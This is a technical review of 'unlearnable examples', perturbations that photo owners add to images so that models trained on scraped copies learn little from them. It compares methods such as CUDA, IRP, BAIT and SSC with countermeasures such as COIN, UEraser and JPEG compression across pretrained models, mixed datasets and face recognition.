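CUDA, which Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi introduced in 2023, blurs the images in each class with a different random filter. The filter replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, where one weight is 1 and the others are small random numbers. All pictures of cats therefore have one slight blur and all pictures of frogs another, and a network can learn to recognise the blur. CUDA has no perturbation budget, because the change at each pixel depends on the picture.

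Established countermeasures do poorly against CUDA. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images protected with CUDA. Test accuracy was 26.49% with ordinary training, 29.77% with orthogonal projection, 30.67% with AVATAR and 39.85% with UEraser. Adversarial training was the best existing countermeasure, at 50.59%.

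They then designed COIN, a countermeasure for this kind of protection. COIN replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the four pixels nearest to a random point, which lies up to two pixels away horizontally and vertically. The resulting distortion varies within and between pictures, so pictures of the same class no longer share a consistent blur. Accuracy rose to 71.90%. COIN also raised accuracy against OPS, which it was not designed for, from 28.4% to 80.1%. It did much less on large photos, raising accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 25.74% to 37.80%, no better than adversarial training.

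A trainer also needs to know when to use COIN. Li, Wang and colleagues noticed that filtering leaves the edges of a picture slightly dark, so they add up the colour values along the four edges and give the totals to a support vector machine. When half the pictures in a collection had filter-based protection, this test was right 88–91% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% of the time on larger photos. But the dark edge is a side effect of how the filter treats the border, and a protector could probably remove it by cropping a few pixels.

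#### Imperfect restoration

IRP, by Huang, Styborski and colleagues, has the best worst-case result of the methods described here. It first blurs each class with a CUDA filter. It then finds, for each class, the filter that restores the original pixel values with the least squared error over all pictures of the class. The restored pictures are sharper than the blurred ones, but the restoration can't be perfect, so a more complex trace of the class remains.

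The tests covered ordinary, self-supervised and adversarial training, Cutout, CutMix, Mixup, and greyscale combined with JPEG compression. On CIFAR-10, the highest accuracy from training on IRP-protected images was 43.24%, reached with self-supervised training. CUDA was the next best protection, with a highest accuracy of 66.58%, and six of the other seven methods allowed between 85% and 90%. On 100 ImageNet classes, the highest accuracy under IRP was 22.10%.

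These figures will probably rise, because the main comparison leaves out UEraser, diffusion models and COIN, which was designed against IRP's close relative. It also applies greyscale and JPEG together, which may hide how well JPEG works alone. On CUDA, the combination gave 21.94%, but Li, Wang and colleagues got 45.10% with only JPEG.

Some of IRP's results also look stronger than they are because the baseline is low. A vision transformer (a newer type of network) reached 35.39% accuracy after adversarial training on IRP-protected pictures, but it reached only 47.84% after the same training on clean pictures, so IRP lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

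IRP's changes are not especially small, either. Its images have a structural similarity of 0.775 to the originals, compared with 0.561 for CUDA's and 1 for an identical copy. They are clearer than CUDA's, but only a study with photo owners could show whether people would post them.

### Does removal cost the trainer too much?

Even if countermeasures work, a protector might argue that they make scraping unattractive because they take computing time or lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. The loss of accuracy is easy to measure by applying a countermeasure to pictures that were never protected. The figures below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and come from the three papers that supplied the last column of the earlier table.

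| Countermeasure | Accuracy on clean pictures, without → with (%) | Extra work for the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| UEraser-Lite | 94.78 → 93.94 | One strong augmentation per picture |
| UEraser | 94.78 → 93.66 | Five versions of each picture in the first part of training |
| Adversarial training, radius 1/255 | 94.66 → 93.74 | About ten extra passes through the network per step |
| Adversarial training, radius 4/255 | 93.86 → 89.57 | The same |
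| Self-supervised training | 93.86 → 90.55 | A separate training stage without labels |
| Greyscale and JPEG together | 93.86 → 82.40 | One quick conversion of each picture |

The argument that removing protection requires too much computation or loses too much accuracy has some force against the older countermeasures. Compression takes almost no computation but lowers accuracy by more than 11 points, because it destroys real detail too. Adversarial training increases computation roughly tenfold and reduces accuracy more on larger images. On an ImageNet subset, Fang and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy from 80.66% to 66.62% at a radius of 4/255. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* argues that generative models are also hard to use on very large collections because they are complex and need extra data.

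UEraser is much harder for the protector to deal with. It lowers accuracy on clean pictures by about one point, and the Lite version needs no extra passes through the network. It does need longer training. Qin and colleagues used 200 epochs for Lite and 300 for the full benchmark version. But a few times the usual computing bill is unlikely to deter a company that trains commercial models. The trainer can also limit the loss of accuracy by applying a countermeasure only to pictures that a detector flags.

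Robust protection also requires a lot of computation from the protector. Fang and colleagues needed 0.4 hours on one graphics processor to make EM perturbations for CIFAR-10, 22.6 hours for REM and 5.6 hours for their own method. For the ImageNet subset, REM took 51.2 hours on four processors. A large photo-sharing service could manage this, but for someone protecting forty photos on a phone, the extra computation may well be a bigger obstacle than running UEraser is for the company scraping them.

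## Does protection work when training starts from a pretrained model?

Nearly all the accuracies so far come from networks that started with random parameters. Researchers have good reason to test this way, because random parameters contain no information about images, so anything the network can do after training must come from the images it trained on.

A company would probably download a pretrained model and adapt it to its own pictures. The parameters of such a model (also called weights) have already been fitted to a large collection such as ImageNet. Most practitioners work this way because training from random parameters takes many labelled pictures and a lot of computing time. A company with only forty photos of each person has even more reason to do so.

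The trainer can adapt the model in two ways. Full fine-tuning continues training from the downloaded weights and can change all of them. Alternatively, the trainer can freeze some layers, which keeps their weights fixed, and train only the rest. A ResNet-18 has an initial convolution, four blocks of layers, and a final layer that turns the features into a score for each class. The early blocks mostly detect edges and textures, which the later blocks combine into larger patterns. Some trainers freeze everything except the final layer, which is quick and needs little data.

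### Full fine-tuning

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, tested EM on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy after full fine-tuning was 66.05%, compared with 18.89% when training started from random weights. When they trained only the final layer, accuracy was 85.15%, 8 points below the result for clean images. That last test favoured the protector, because Lu and colleagues computed the perturbations using the same frozen layers as the trainer.

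In March 2026, *When Priors Backfire* extended the test to more methods. It describes the behaviour of unlearnable examples on pretrained models as unexplored, which overlooks the 2024 results. The table shows the accuracies it reports for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with full fine-tuning in the last column. TUE (transferable unlearnable examples) and GUE (game unlearnable examples) are later methods, and BAIT is the paper's own.

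| Training images | From random weights (%) | From ImageNet weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Not given | 84.10 |
| EM | 16.42 | 61.82 |
| REM | 15.18 | 74.46 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 54.20 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 82.72 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 |

With pretrained weights, EM removes only 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, compared with 92% in Huang and colleagues' class-wise experiment. TUE is the second-best method when training starts from random weights but the worst when it starts from pretrained ones, where it lowers accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. A ResNet-50 still reached 71.42% accuracy under GUE and a DenseNet-121 reached 72.31%, although GUE looks like an exception to this weak protection.

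How much protection is lost also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, EM lowered the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy only from 55.73% to 55.53%, which is essentially no protection. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it still lowered accuracy from 90.96% to 37.55%, perhaps because features learned from ImageNet photos are less useful for reading digits.

The clean baseline of 84.10% is surprisingly low. A ResNet-18 usually reaches about 94% on CIFAR-10 from random weights, so pretraining seems to have made the model worse. The likely reasons are a low learning rate (0.001) and images much smaller than those the network was built for. Lu and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels and reached 95.09% with clean ones. A trainer who did the same might therefore get more than 61.82% with EM-protected images.

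### Why a head start weakens the shortcut

To check that the pretrained features were responsible, *When Priors Backfire* replaced the layers of the pretrained ResNet-18 with randomly initialised ones, a few at a time, until none were pretrained. After each replacement, it trained the network on protected CIFAR-10 images. Test accuracy fell steadily as fewer pretrained layers remained. A randomly initialised ResNet-18 can learn CIFAR-10 well from clean images, so losing the head start from pretraining is unlikely to explain the fall on its own.

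It also measured how far the parameters moved during training. Starting from random weights, they moved very little on EM-protected pictures, as expected if the perturbation quickly brings the loss close to zero. Starting from pretrained weights, they moved about as far as they did on clean pictures, and training and test accuracy rose together, so the pretrained model was evidently learning from the pictures themselves.

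The earlier two-feature example gives a rough idea of why. There the true feature matches the label for 90% of images and the added feature, half as large, matches it for all of them. If both weights start at zero, the model gives every correct label a probability of 0.5, and the first push on the added feature's weight has a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose that pretraining has already set the true feature's weight to its best value for clean images, ln 9. The correct label then has a probability of 0.9 for most images and 0.1 for the rest, so the push is

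0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09

The shortcut still lowers the loss, but the model learns it much more slowly. With enough training, the model in this example would still come to rely mostly on the shortcut, so protection may depend a good deal on the length of training and the learning rate.

### BAIT

EM's perturbations lower the loss for the correct label. In a pretrained surrogate, the picture itself already does much of that, which leaves the perturbation with little to add. BAIT (short for "binding artificial perturbations to incorrect targets") sets the perturbation against the picture instead. It solves

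min over δ of E_train[ L(f(x_i + δ_j; θ), y_j) ], where j ≠ i

where θ = arg min over θ of E_train[ L(f(x_i + δ_i; θ), y_i) ]

x_i is an image of class i, y_i is that class's label, and δ_i is its class-wise perturbation. Suppose class i is "cat" and class j is "truck". In the first line, the protector adds the truck perturbation to a cat image and adjusts the perturbation until the surrogate classifies the image as "truck", which means the perturbation influences the prediction more than the cat does. In the second line, the surrogate trains on cat images that carry the cat perturbation and the label "cat", just as the trainer's model will.

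The protector uses the wrong labels only when computing the perturbations. The published cat images carry the cat perturbation and their correct label. This is the opposite of TAP, which publishes cat images with features of a frog.

BAIT approximates this two-level problem by looking only one training step ahead:

1. Copy the surrogate and train the copy for one step on images with their own class's perturbation.
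2. Put another class's perturbation on each image, and adjust it so that the copy is more likely to give that other class's label.
3. Train the surrogate itself for one step with the new perturbations, then repeat.

The optimisation uses harder wrong classes as it goes on. It starts with the wrong class to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability, then uses a random wrong class, and finally the one with the lowest probability. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.68% with only the first stage, 20.60% with the first two, and 14.40% with all three.

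Using a pretrained surrogate adds little protection. With EM, it lowered accuracy only from 61.82% to 59.84%. With BAIT on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 22.83% with a randomly initialised surrogate and 20.77% with a pretrained one. BAIT's improvement over EM therefore seems to come mainly from its wrong-label objective.

The 14.40% accuracy under BAIT is close to chance, but the test favoured the protector, whose surrogate was the same network as the trainer's, with the same ImageNet weights. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 20.77%, about twenty times chance. BAIT's perturbations are class-wise, so it probably has their usual weakness against a trainer who sorts the pictures into different classes.

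### Freezing the early layers

In May 2026, *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* looked at what happens when the trainer freezes part of a pretrained ResNet-18. The table gives some of its results on CIFAR-10.

| Frozen blocks | Clean (%) | EM (%) | NTGA (%) | REM (%) | AR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 90.54 | 64.93 | 67.12 | 45.76 | 79.27 |
| First only | 95.21 | 55.48 | 29.34 | 29.38 | 33.61 |
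| Third and fourth | 93.42 | 43.15 | 14.57 | 24.83 | 12.41 |
| None | 93.40 | 18.47 | 11.83 | 17.25 | 13.91 |

The "None" row is a baseline trained from random weights, so this comparison has no result for full fine-tuning. The paper's caption describes the row as full training without frozen layers, which could also mean full fine-tuning of the pretrained weights. However, the same accuracies for all the protection methods appear in a later table under "Full Training", which the paper defines as training from random weights, and the discussion of EM's 18.47% also describes it as training from scratch. That figure would contradict the 61.82% in *When Priors Backfire* only if it came from full fine-tuning.

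Protection depends heavily on which layers the trainer freezes. AR still gives excellent protection when the trainer freezes the last two blocks, but lowers accuracy by only 11 points when the trainer freezes the first two. *When Priors Backfire* froze one block at a time and found a similar pattern. Freezing the first or second block raised accuracy for several methods, while freezing the third or fourth lowered it. Both results fit Dang and colleagues' earlier success with slowing learning in the early layers.

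#### Early layers as filters

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* attributes this to pretrained early layers filtering out patterns that don't resemble natural images. In a pretrained network with frozen early layers, the features extracted from a clean picture and from its protected version had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the early blocks (1 means they point in the same direction). In a network trained from random weights on protected pictures, the similarity fell steadily with depth.

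The proposed cause is a difference in spatial frequency. Most of the energy in a natural photo is in low frequencies, which are gradual changes across the picture, such as the outline of a dog against grass. Perturbations have relatively more energy in middle and high frequencies, where brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Layers trained on natural photos should respond less to these higher frequencies.

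In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed the high frequencies from protected pictures before training, and existing protection methods lost much of their effect. This is separate evidence for the claim that the perturbations' energy lies in the high frequencies, but it doesn't show that pretrained layers remove that energy.

There may be a simpler explanation for the similarity measurements. A network that trains on protected pictures can develop filters that amplify the perturbation, which frozen layers can't do. For example, early convolutions could easily learn to detect AR's patterns. Freezing might therefore help the trainer even if the frozen layers weren't especially good at filtering out the perturbation. Freezing early layers with random weights could help separate the two explanations.

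The paper's best evidence for filtering is an experiment that attaches extra classifiers to the early layers during pretraining, so that those layers produce features that better distinguish classes. It then freezes the early layers and trains on protected CIFAR-10 pictures. As the weight on the extra classifiers rose from 1 to 7, accuracy rose from 66.47% to 80.57% for EM and from 54.15% to 66.78% for REM. However, better early features could also raise accuracy on clean pictures, and the comparison has no clean baselines to rule that out.

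### Shallow Semantic Camouflage

If early layers filter out unnatural patterns, the protector needs perturbations that get through them. Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), the method proposed in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tries to achieve this by changing how the surrogate trains. The surrogate's loss is

L(f(x + δ_x; θ), y) + λR

where R measures how much its early features on the protected picture differ from those of a frozen reference model on the clean picture. The weight λ sets how much this difference counts.

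The method compares the features through Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of feature channels responds together. These matrices describe textures well but don't record where they appear in the image. After training the surrogate for a few steps with this loss, the protector changes the perturbation to lower the surrogate's ordinary classification loss, keeping the perturbation within 8/255. The protector restores the surrogate's earlier weights before the next round.

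The extra term affects the perturbation only indirectly, through the surrogate. It keeps the surrogate's early layers from adapting to the noise, so a perturbation can lower the loss only by acting on features similar to those of the reference model.

On CIFAR-10, SSC protects images clearly better than the older methods, EM and REM, when the trainer starts from ImageNet weights and freezes the early layers. A model trained this way on SSC-protected images reached 32.96% accuracy, compared with 65.19% for EM and 50.42% for REM. The SSC result is still more than three times the accuracy of guessing, whereas a model trained from random weights reached 12.34%. On CIFAR-100 with ImageNet weights, accuracy with SSC was 24.39%, where guessing gives 1%.

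### Comparing BAIT and SSC

SSC's 32.96% is more than twice BAIT's 14.40%, but the two tests differ too much for a ranking.

| | *When Priors Backfire* | *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the trainer can change | All | Those after the frozen early layers |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | "Standard" schedule, with no starting value |
| Clean baseline | 84.10% | 90.54% with the first two blocks frozen |
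| EM | 61.82% | 64.93% with the first two blocks frozen |
| REM | 74.46% | 45.76% with the first two blocks frozen |
| Paper's own method | BAIT, 14.40% | SSC, 32.96% in the main comparison |

SSC's main comparison may not use the same frozen layers as the other figures in its column. SSC says that the trainer freezes the initial convolution and "layer1", and that this setting gave the highest accuracy, but in its earlier comparison the highest accuracies came from freezing the first two blocks. AR's accuracy is 79.27% in the earlier comparison and 64.05% in the main one, so the two setups probably differ in more than what the frozen layers are called.

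The two papers agree that EM loses most of its protection, but they disagree about REM, which protects less than EM under full fine-tuning and considerably more when the trainer freezes early layers. The frozen layers, the learning rate or the way each group made the perturbations could explain the difference. Neither paper tests the other's method. BAIT remained relatively effective when the trainer froze early layers, but nobody has shown how well SSC protects under full fine-tuning. This gap is serious because a trainer can easily choose either full fine-tuning or frozen early layers.

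### Pretrained weights the protector did not use

A protector can find out which pretrained models are popular, but not which one a particular trainer will download. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* shows that a mismatch can weaken protection. Accuracy was 28% when the perturbations were computed with the trainer's own ImageNet weights. With the same perturbations, it was 45% or more when the trainer used a different set of ImageNet weights or weights from CIFAR-100.

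BAIT transferred better than EM. When BAIT used an ImageNet surrogate, models trained on protected CIFAR-10 images reached 20.58% accuracy starting from CIFAR-100 weights and 9.75% starting from SVHN weights, compared with 48.58% and 28.33% for EM in the same tests. The lower SVHN figures don't necessarily mean stronger protection, because a model pretrained on house numbers may also do worse on clean pictures of animals and vehicles. With SSC, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 22.68% with weights from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, to 38.27% with weights from CIFAR-100.

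Protection is also somewhat less certain when the trainer uses a different network from the one used to make the perturbations. With SSC perturbations made on a ResNet-18, a pretrained DenseNet-121 reached 27.95% accuracy and a VGG-11 reached 42.17%. BAIT protected better than the older methods on every network tested, including three pretrained vision transformers, but protection was generally weaker on the transformers. One of them reached more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 despite TUE protection.

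Results on larger photos are less encouraging. *When Priors Backfire* developed its perturbations on CIFAR-10 and then applied them to 100 ImageNet classes. It pretrained the trainer's model on 100 other ImageNet classes so that the model would not have already seen the test classes. The model reached 24.22% accuracy with BAIT, compared with 51.98% with EM. That is a large improvement, but 24.22% is still well above the 1% expected from guessing, and a real trainer could start from a model pretrained on far more than 100 classes.

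### CLIP and larger models

CLIP learned to match images to captions from more than 400 million pairs. So far it has mostly helped the protector, for example as the surrogate in *Unlearnable Clusters*. The tests of BAIT and SSC don't use it as the trainer's model. *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (2024) considers a trainer who uses protected image-caption pairs to train CLIP from scratch or fine-tune the pretrained version, but its method alters the captions as well as the images.

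*The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, may be more resistant to existing methods because of their broader training and larger capacity. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Learn*, tested protection against these models with MMGuard, which perturbs the image and also inserts a few words into the accompanying text. They computed the protection with two models and tried it on five others. Most drops in accuracy were between three and seven points.

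A pretrained model can already answer many questions before it trains on the protected data, so its later score should be compared with its score before fine-tuning, not with guessing. On questions about text in photos, Google's Gemma 3 scored 54.5% before fine-tuning, 83.0% after fine-tuning on clean data and 75.5% after fine-tuning on protected data. The protected data therefore gave nearly three-quarters of the improvement that clean data did, although some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

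Perturbing only the image was less reliable. On questions about everyday scenes, it raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.2 from 56.6% to 61.4%. Someone who posts a photo without text would have only this weaker protection.

### Countermeasures

Ordinary augmentation did little to weaken BAIT's protection. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 13.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Cutout, 14.58% with CutMix and 21.08% with Mixup. Moderate JPEG compression didn't help much either: accuracy was 17.12% at quality 50 and 27.48% at quality 20.

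At JPEG quality 10, however, accuracy rose to 68.08%, less than 6 points below the 73.95% for clean pictures with the same compression. *When Priors Backfire* discounts this result because such strong compression visibly damages the pictures. That damage would matter to someone posting a photo, but not to a trainer who only needs an accurate model. The paper also doesn't test greyscale or UEraser, which recovered more accuracy than JPEG did against several older protection methods.

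SSC has had less testing of this kind, and its experiments don't include compression or augmentation designed to remove perturbations. However, the extra classifiers used in the filtering experiment work as a countermeasure, raising accuracy on SSC-protected CIFAR-10 pictures to 55.29% at their highest weight. This takes more effort than compressing a file because the trainer has to pretrain a model specially, but the trainer can then reuse it for every collection they scrape.

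## What happens when only some images are protected?

Most real collections would mix protected and unprotected images, but most scores so far come from fully protected ones. Huang and colleagues expected that only some web users would adopt the technique, or that someone might protect only one class of medical data. Fowl and colleagues point out that even if a social network altered every upload from now on, a scraper could still have copies from before the change.

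With a mixed collection, a protector might want to spoil the trainer's whole model. A more modest aim is that the protected images should add nothing to it, as if the trainer had never collected them. These aims need different comparisons:

damage = A(all images unaltered) − A(mixture)

contribution = A(mixture) − A(unaltered images alone)

Here A is clean test accuracy. Spoiling the model requires a lot of damage, while the modest aim requires only a contribution of zero or less. Liu and colleagues define unlearnability by contribution.

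Whether an experiment looks successful can depend on the comparison. In 2023, Qin and colleagues tested four methods with 20% to 80% of CIFAR-10 protected and concluded that protecting a small share mostly nullified the effect. That is a fair conclusion about damage to a model's accuracy, but they didn't plot the accuracy of models trained on the unaltered images alone, so their results don't show how much the protected images contributed.

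### Scattered protected images

Huang and colleagues added sample-wise EM perturbations to a random part of CIFAR-10, then trained one ResNet-18 on the mixture and another on the unaltered part alone. With all 50,000 images unaltered, accuracy was 94.95%.

| Share protected | Unaltered images alone (%) | Mixture (%) | Damage (points) | Contribution (points) | What the same images would add unaltered (points) |
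|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75 | 94.38 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.20 |
| 40% | 92.56 | 93.10 | 1.85 | 0.54 | 2.39 |
| 60% | 89.77 | 91.90 | 3.05 | 2.13 | 5.18 |
| 80% | 84.30 | 86.85 | 8.10 | 2.55 | 10.65 |

In the last row, training on only the 10,000 unaltered images gives 84.30% accuracy. Adding the other 40,000 without perturbations would raise accuracy by 10.65 points, but adding them with perturbations raises it by only 2.55. The protected images therefore provide about 24% of the accuracy gain they would have provided without perturbations. The figure is 41% when 60% of the images are protected and 23% when 40% are.

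Protecting only some of the images is a weak way to sabotage training. Accuracy falls by 8 points when four-fifths of the collection is perturbed, compared with 75 points when all of it is. Partial protection works fairly well, though not completely, at keeping the model from learning from the protected images.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, especially in the upper rows. With 20% protected, the protected images appear to supply 53% of their normal value, but this is only 0.63 points out of 1.20. Huang and colleagues' main experiment gives 94.77% for the same network on unaltered images, and using that figure instead raises the 53% to 62%. With 80% protected, the same substitution changes the result by less than one percentage point. The 41% may also be partly noise, because class-wise perturbations give 26% with the same share protected.

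Fowl and colleagues found even smaller contributions with TAP. A ResNet-18 trained on an unaltered fifth of CIFAR-10 reached 87.90% accuracy, and adding the protected images raised this to 88.23%, about 5% of the gain they would have given unprotected. With half the collection protected, the mixture scored 0.28 points below the unaltered half alone. The stated spread in these tests is under 0.1 points, so the difference may be real, but it is too small to matter to a trainer. With half of the full ImageNet collection protected, the mixture scored 61.20% and the unaltered half alone 62.79%. Fowl and colleagues conclude that a trainer would do just as well to discard the protected images.

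That conclusion slightly overstates the protection when clean images are scarce. With 90% of CIFAR-10 protected, TAP images raised accuracy from 82.30% to 85.34%, about a quarter of the gain that unaltered images would have given.

### Why the unaltered images still work

Liu and colleagues explain the lack of damage by looking at a single training step. Let s be the share of protected images, L_c the average loss on the clean images and L_u the average loss on the protected ones. With step size α, one step changes the clean loss by approximately

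−α ∇L_c · [ s∇L_u + (1 − s)∇L_c ]

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the product of ∇L_c and ∇L_u is zero, which leaves

−α(1 − s)‖∇L_c‖²

The protected images then affect learning from the clean ones only by making each training step less productive. With 80% of the images protected, a step makes a fifth as much progress as a step on clean images alone. But a pass through the full set has five times as many steps as a pass through the clean images, so the two passes make roughly the same progress.

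To check the assumption, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients for clean images and those for protected versions of the same images (0 means perpendicular). After ten epochs, the similarity was within 0.1 of zero for all eight methods tested. But after one epoch, it was above 0.99 for five of them, including TAP and AR. The gradients for protected and clean images then pointed in almost the same direction, so the model could have learned something useful from the protected images. The measurements also come from models trained entirely on protected images, although the argument is about mixtures. They make it plausible that protected images do little damage, but don't establish that these images contribute nothing.

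### Mixing experiments from 2026

Liu and colleagues also trained on mixtures in which 90% of CIFAR-10 carried perturbations. Training on the clean 10% alone gave 68.78% accuracy. Adding EM images raised this to 70.37%, adding their own PIL images raised it to 74.81%, and adding TAP images raised it to 80.40%. Training on the full clean dataset gave about 92%, so the TAP images added roughly half the accuracy they would have added without perturbations. Yet when every image was protected, TAP gave lower accuracy than EM in the same paper, so a method's score under full protection is evidently a poor guide to how much its images add to a mixture.

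These results are noisy, though. With REM, accuracy rose from 83.13% to 86.93% when the protected share increased from 60% to 70%, although more protection should not raise accuracy. EM's 1.6-point contribution could easily be noise, but TAP's 11.6-point contribution probably isn't. Liu and colleagues report that, for PIL, adding 45,000 protected images helped the model less than adding 5,000 clean ones would have.

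For most methods, protected images contribute more to accuracy when training starts from a pretrained model. *When Priors Backfire* fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on mixtures of clean and protected images and averaged the results over five runs. Accuracy was 84.10% with all images clean and 67.57% with a clean tenth of the images alone. The table shows the accuracy when the other nine-tenths were included with perturbations.

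| Method | Mixture (%) | Contribution (points) | Share of normal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUE | 82.97 | 15.40 | 93% |
| REM | 79.81 | 12.24 | 74% |
| EM | 77.28 | 9.71 | 59% |
| LSP | 74.91 | 7.34 | 44% |
| GUE | 74.50 | 6.93 | 42% |
| BAIT | 71.88 | 4.31 | 26% |

The paper describes the gains from mixing protected images with clean ones as small and concludes that models learn little from the protected images. That conclusion is defensible for BAIT, the paper's own method, which optimises perturbations to outweigh the picture itself, but it is wrong for TUE, whose images helped the trainer almost as much as unprotected ones. The paper also notes that when 10% to 30% of the collection was protected, BAIT mixtures scored below the clean images alone, but only by 0.03 to 0.53 points.

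The best-looking results come from Cai and colleagues, whose method, FUSE, spreads its perturbations over low and high frequencies. With 90% of CIFAR-10 protected, a model trained on the mixture reached 82.93% accuracy, only 0.29 points above one trained on the clean tenth alone. But four of the comparison's clean baselines exactly match Huang and colleagues' 2021 figures, as do the corresponding EM results. Cai and colleagues therefore seem to have taken some of their baselines from a different training setup, which makes a gap of 0.29 points meaningless.

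In their second comparison, which filters out high frequencies before training, adding 10% EM-protected images to the 90% that were clean raised accuracy from 85.39% to 90.53%. Going from 80% to 90% clean images had added only 0.13 points, so 5,000 protected images can hardly explain a gain of five points. One possible explanation is that the mixtures contained unfiltered clean images.

### Protecting every image of a class

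So far the protected images have been scattered at random over all ten classes. Huang and colleagues also protected every training picture of a bird and left the other nine classes unprotected. With class-wise perturbations, the model misclassified almost all the birds in the test set, but it still recognised the other classes well and rarely mistook their pictures for birds. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern with FUSE, both for birds alone and for several protected classes at once. Accuracy on the protected classes was close to zero.

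Protecting a whole class differs from scattered protection because the trainer has no clean pictures of that class. If some bird pictures in the training set are clean, the model has to learn what birds look like to classify them, but if every one carries the perturbation, it can classify them all correctly from the perturbation alone. The clean pictures of other classes probably reduce accuracy on birds further, because the model can learn from them that a picture without the bird perturbation is never a bird. This would explain why accuracy on birds falls to nearly zero, below the 10% expected from guessing, and why the model mistakes birds for other classes but not other classes for birds.

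Overall accuracy hides most of this effect. If nine classes stay at 95% and birds fall to zero, the average is still 85.5%.

In another test, Huang and colleagues computed perturbations for ship images using CIFAR-10, then added the protected images to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. This resembles a situation where someone protects their photos using the data they have, and a trainer later adds the photos to a larger collection. The finished model could not recognise ships, although it had reached about 60% accuracy on them early in training.

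#### Faces

Someone worried about face recognition wants to protect one class, their own name. Huang and colleagues tested this in the face study mentioned earlier, with 50 protected people among 10,525 others from a collection called WebFace. They computed the perturbations with a ResNet-18 and photos of 100 different people from another collection, CelebA, while the trainer used an Inception-ResNet. The protector therefore didn't need the trainer's network or the rest of the training data, which makes this one of the more realistic experiments on unlearnable examples.

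The model recognised the 50 people 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. Guessing would pick the right name about once in 10,000 tries, so the company could still identify them far more often than by chance. It might not notice that anything was wrong, because the 50 people make up less than 0.5% of the identities. If everyone has the same number of test photos, their protection lowers average accuracy by about a third of a percentage point.

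Fowl and colleagues reduced recognition to 8% with TAP in the same setting. Some of the improvement may come from their surrogate, a face model already trained on WebFace, which gave them an advantage over Huang and colleagues. Both results also assume that the trainer has no unprotected photo of the person to train on, but an old profile picture or a friend's upload could provide one.

Protection was much less effective against face verification, in which the system decides whether two photos show the same person. The system converts each photo into a list of features and compares the lists, so it doesn't need a class for that person. Huang and colleagues tested 6,000 pairs of photos and found that verification still worked well for the protected people, though somewhat less well than for the others. The model had learned to compare faces from the 10,525 unprotected people. According to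 earlier work they cite, 2,622 people are enough to train a good feature extractor.

Disrupting verification required protecting the entire collection, which no individual can do. The area under the ROC curve then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321. This number is the probability that a pair of photos of the same person gets a higher similarity score than a pair of photos of different people, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Verification is much closer than classification to what a company does when it identifies people by comparing a new photo with stored ones, so the 16% figure is the wrong one to use for such a company.

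### Can protected images make a mixture worse?

The methods above do little damage to a model that also trains on plenty of clean images. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that greatly reduces accuracy even in this setting. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on only a clean half of the data reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with EM perturbations raised accuracy to 92.51%, but adding it with the new method's perturbations lowered accuracy to 69.68%, a contribution, in the terms used earlier, of about minus 21 points.

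The method tries to raise the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given population of labelled images:

Bayes error = E_x[ 1 − max over c of p(c | x) ]

Here p(c | x) is the probability that an image x has the label c. In the earlier two-feature example, the true feature matches the label 90% of the time. If that feature is a classifier's only input, the Bayes error is 10%, and training cannot reduce it.

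For real images nobody knows p(c | x), so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from neighbours. A ResNet-18 converts the images into features, and each image gets a weighted vote from the labels of all the others, with similar images counting more. If the vote for an image is 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% frog, that image scores 0.4, the share of the vote for classes other than cat. The protector changes the pixels in small steps to raise the average score over all images, keeping every change within 8/255. This makes the images of each class spread out and overlap with those of other classes. On CIFAR-10, the average score rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

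#### What the proof covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the steps are small enough, the procedure does not lower the estimate, though it may not raise it either. They state the same result for a mixture in which some images must stay unaltered. A separate theorem shows that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of images grows. But the number needed increases exponentially with the number of features, so the theorem gives little assurance that the estimate is accurate for photos, which have many features.

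A bigger limitation is that the guarantee applies to the altered or mixed training images, whereas protection depends on accuracy on ordinary ones. The protector doesn't change the ordinary images, so their Bayes error stays as low as it was. Suppose a trainer's collection has ten classes and 30% of its images are labelled at random. No classifier can match more than 73% of the collection's labels, so the Bayes error is at least 27%. But the best classifier for this collection still gives every image its true class, so it would make no errors on a correctly labelled test set. A high Bayes error in the training data therefore doesn't limit clean test accuracy.

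The bound doesn't explain the experimental results either. An error of 0.2453 would allow about 75% accuracy on the altered images, yet a model trained entirely on them reached only 28.12% on clean ones. Something else must explain most of that drop, perhaps the same mismatch between altered and ordinary images that other methods create. "Provably unlearnable" overstates what the theorems establish, and the case for the method rests on its test results.

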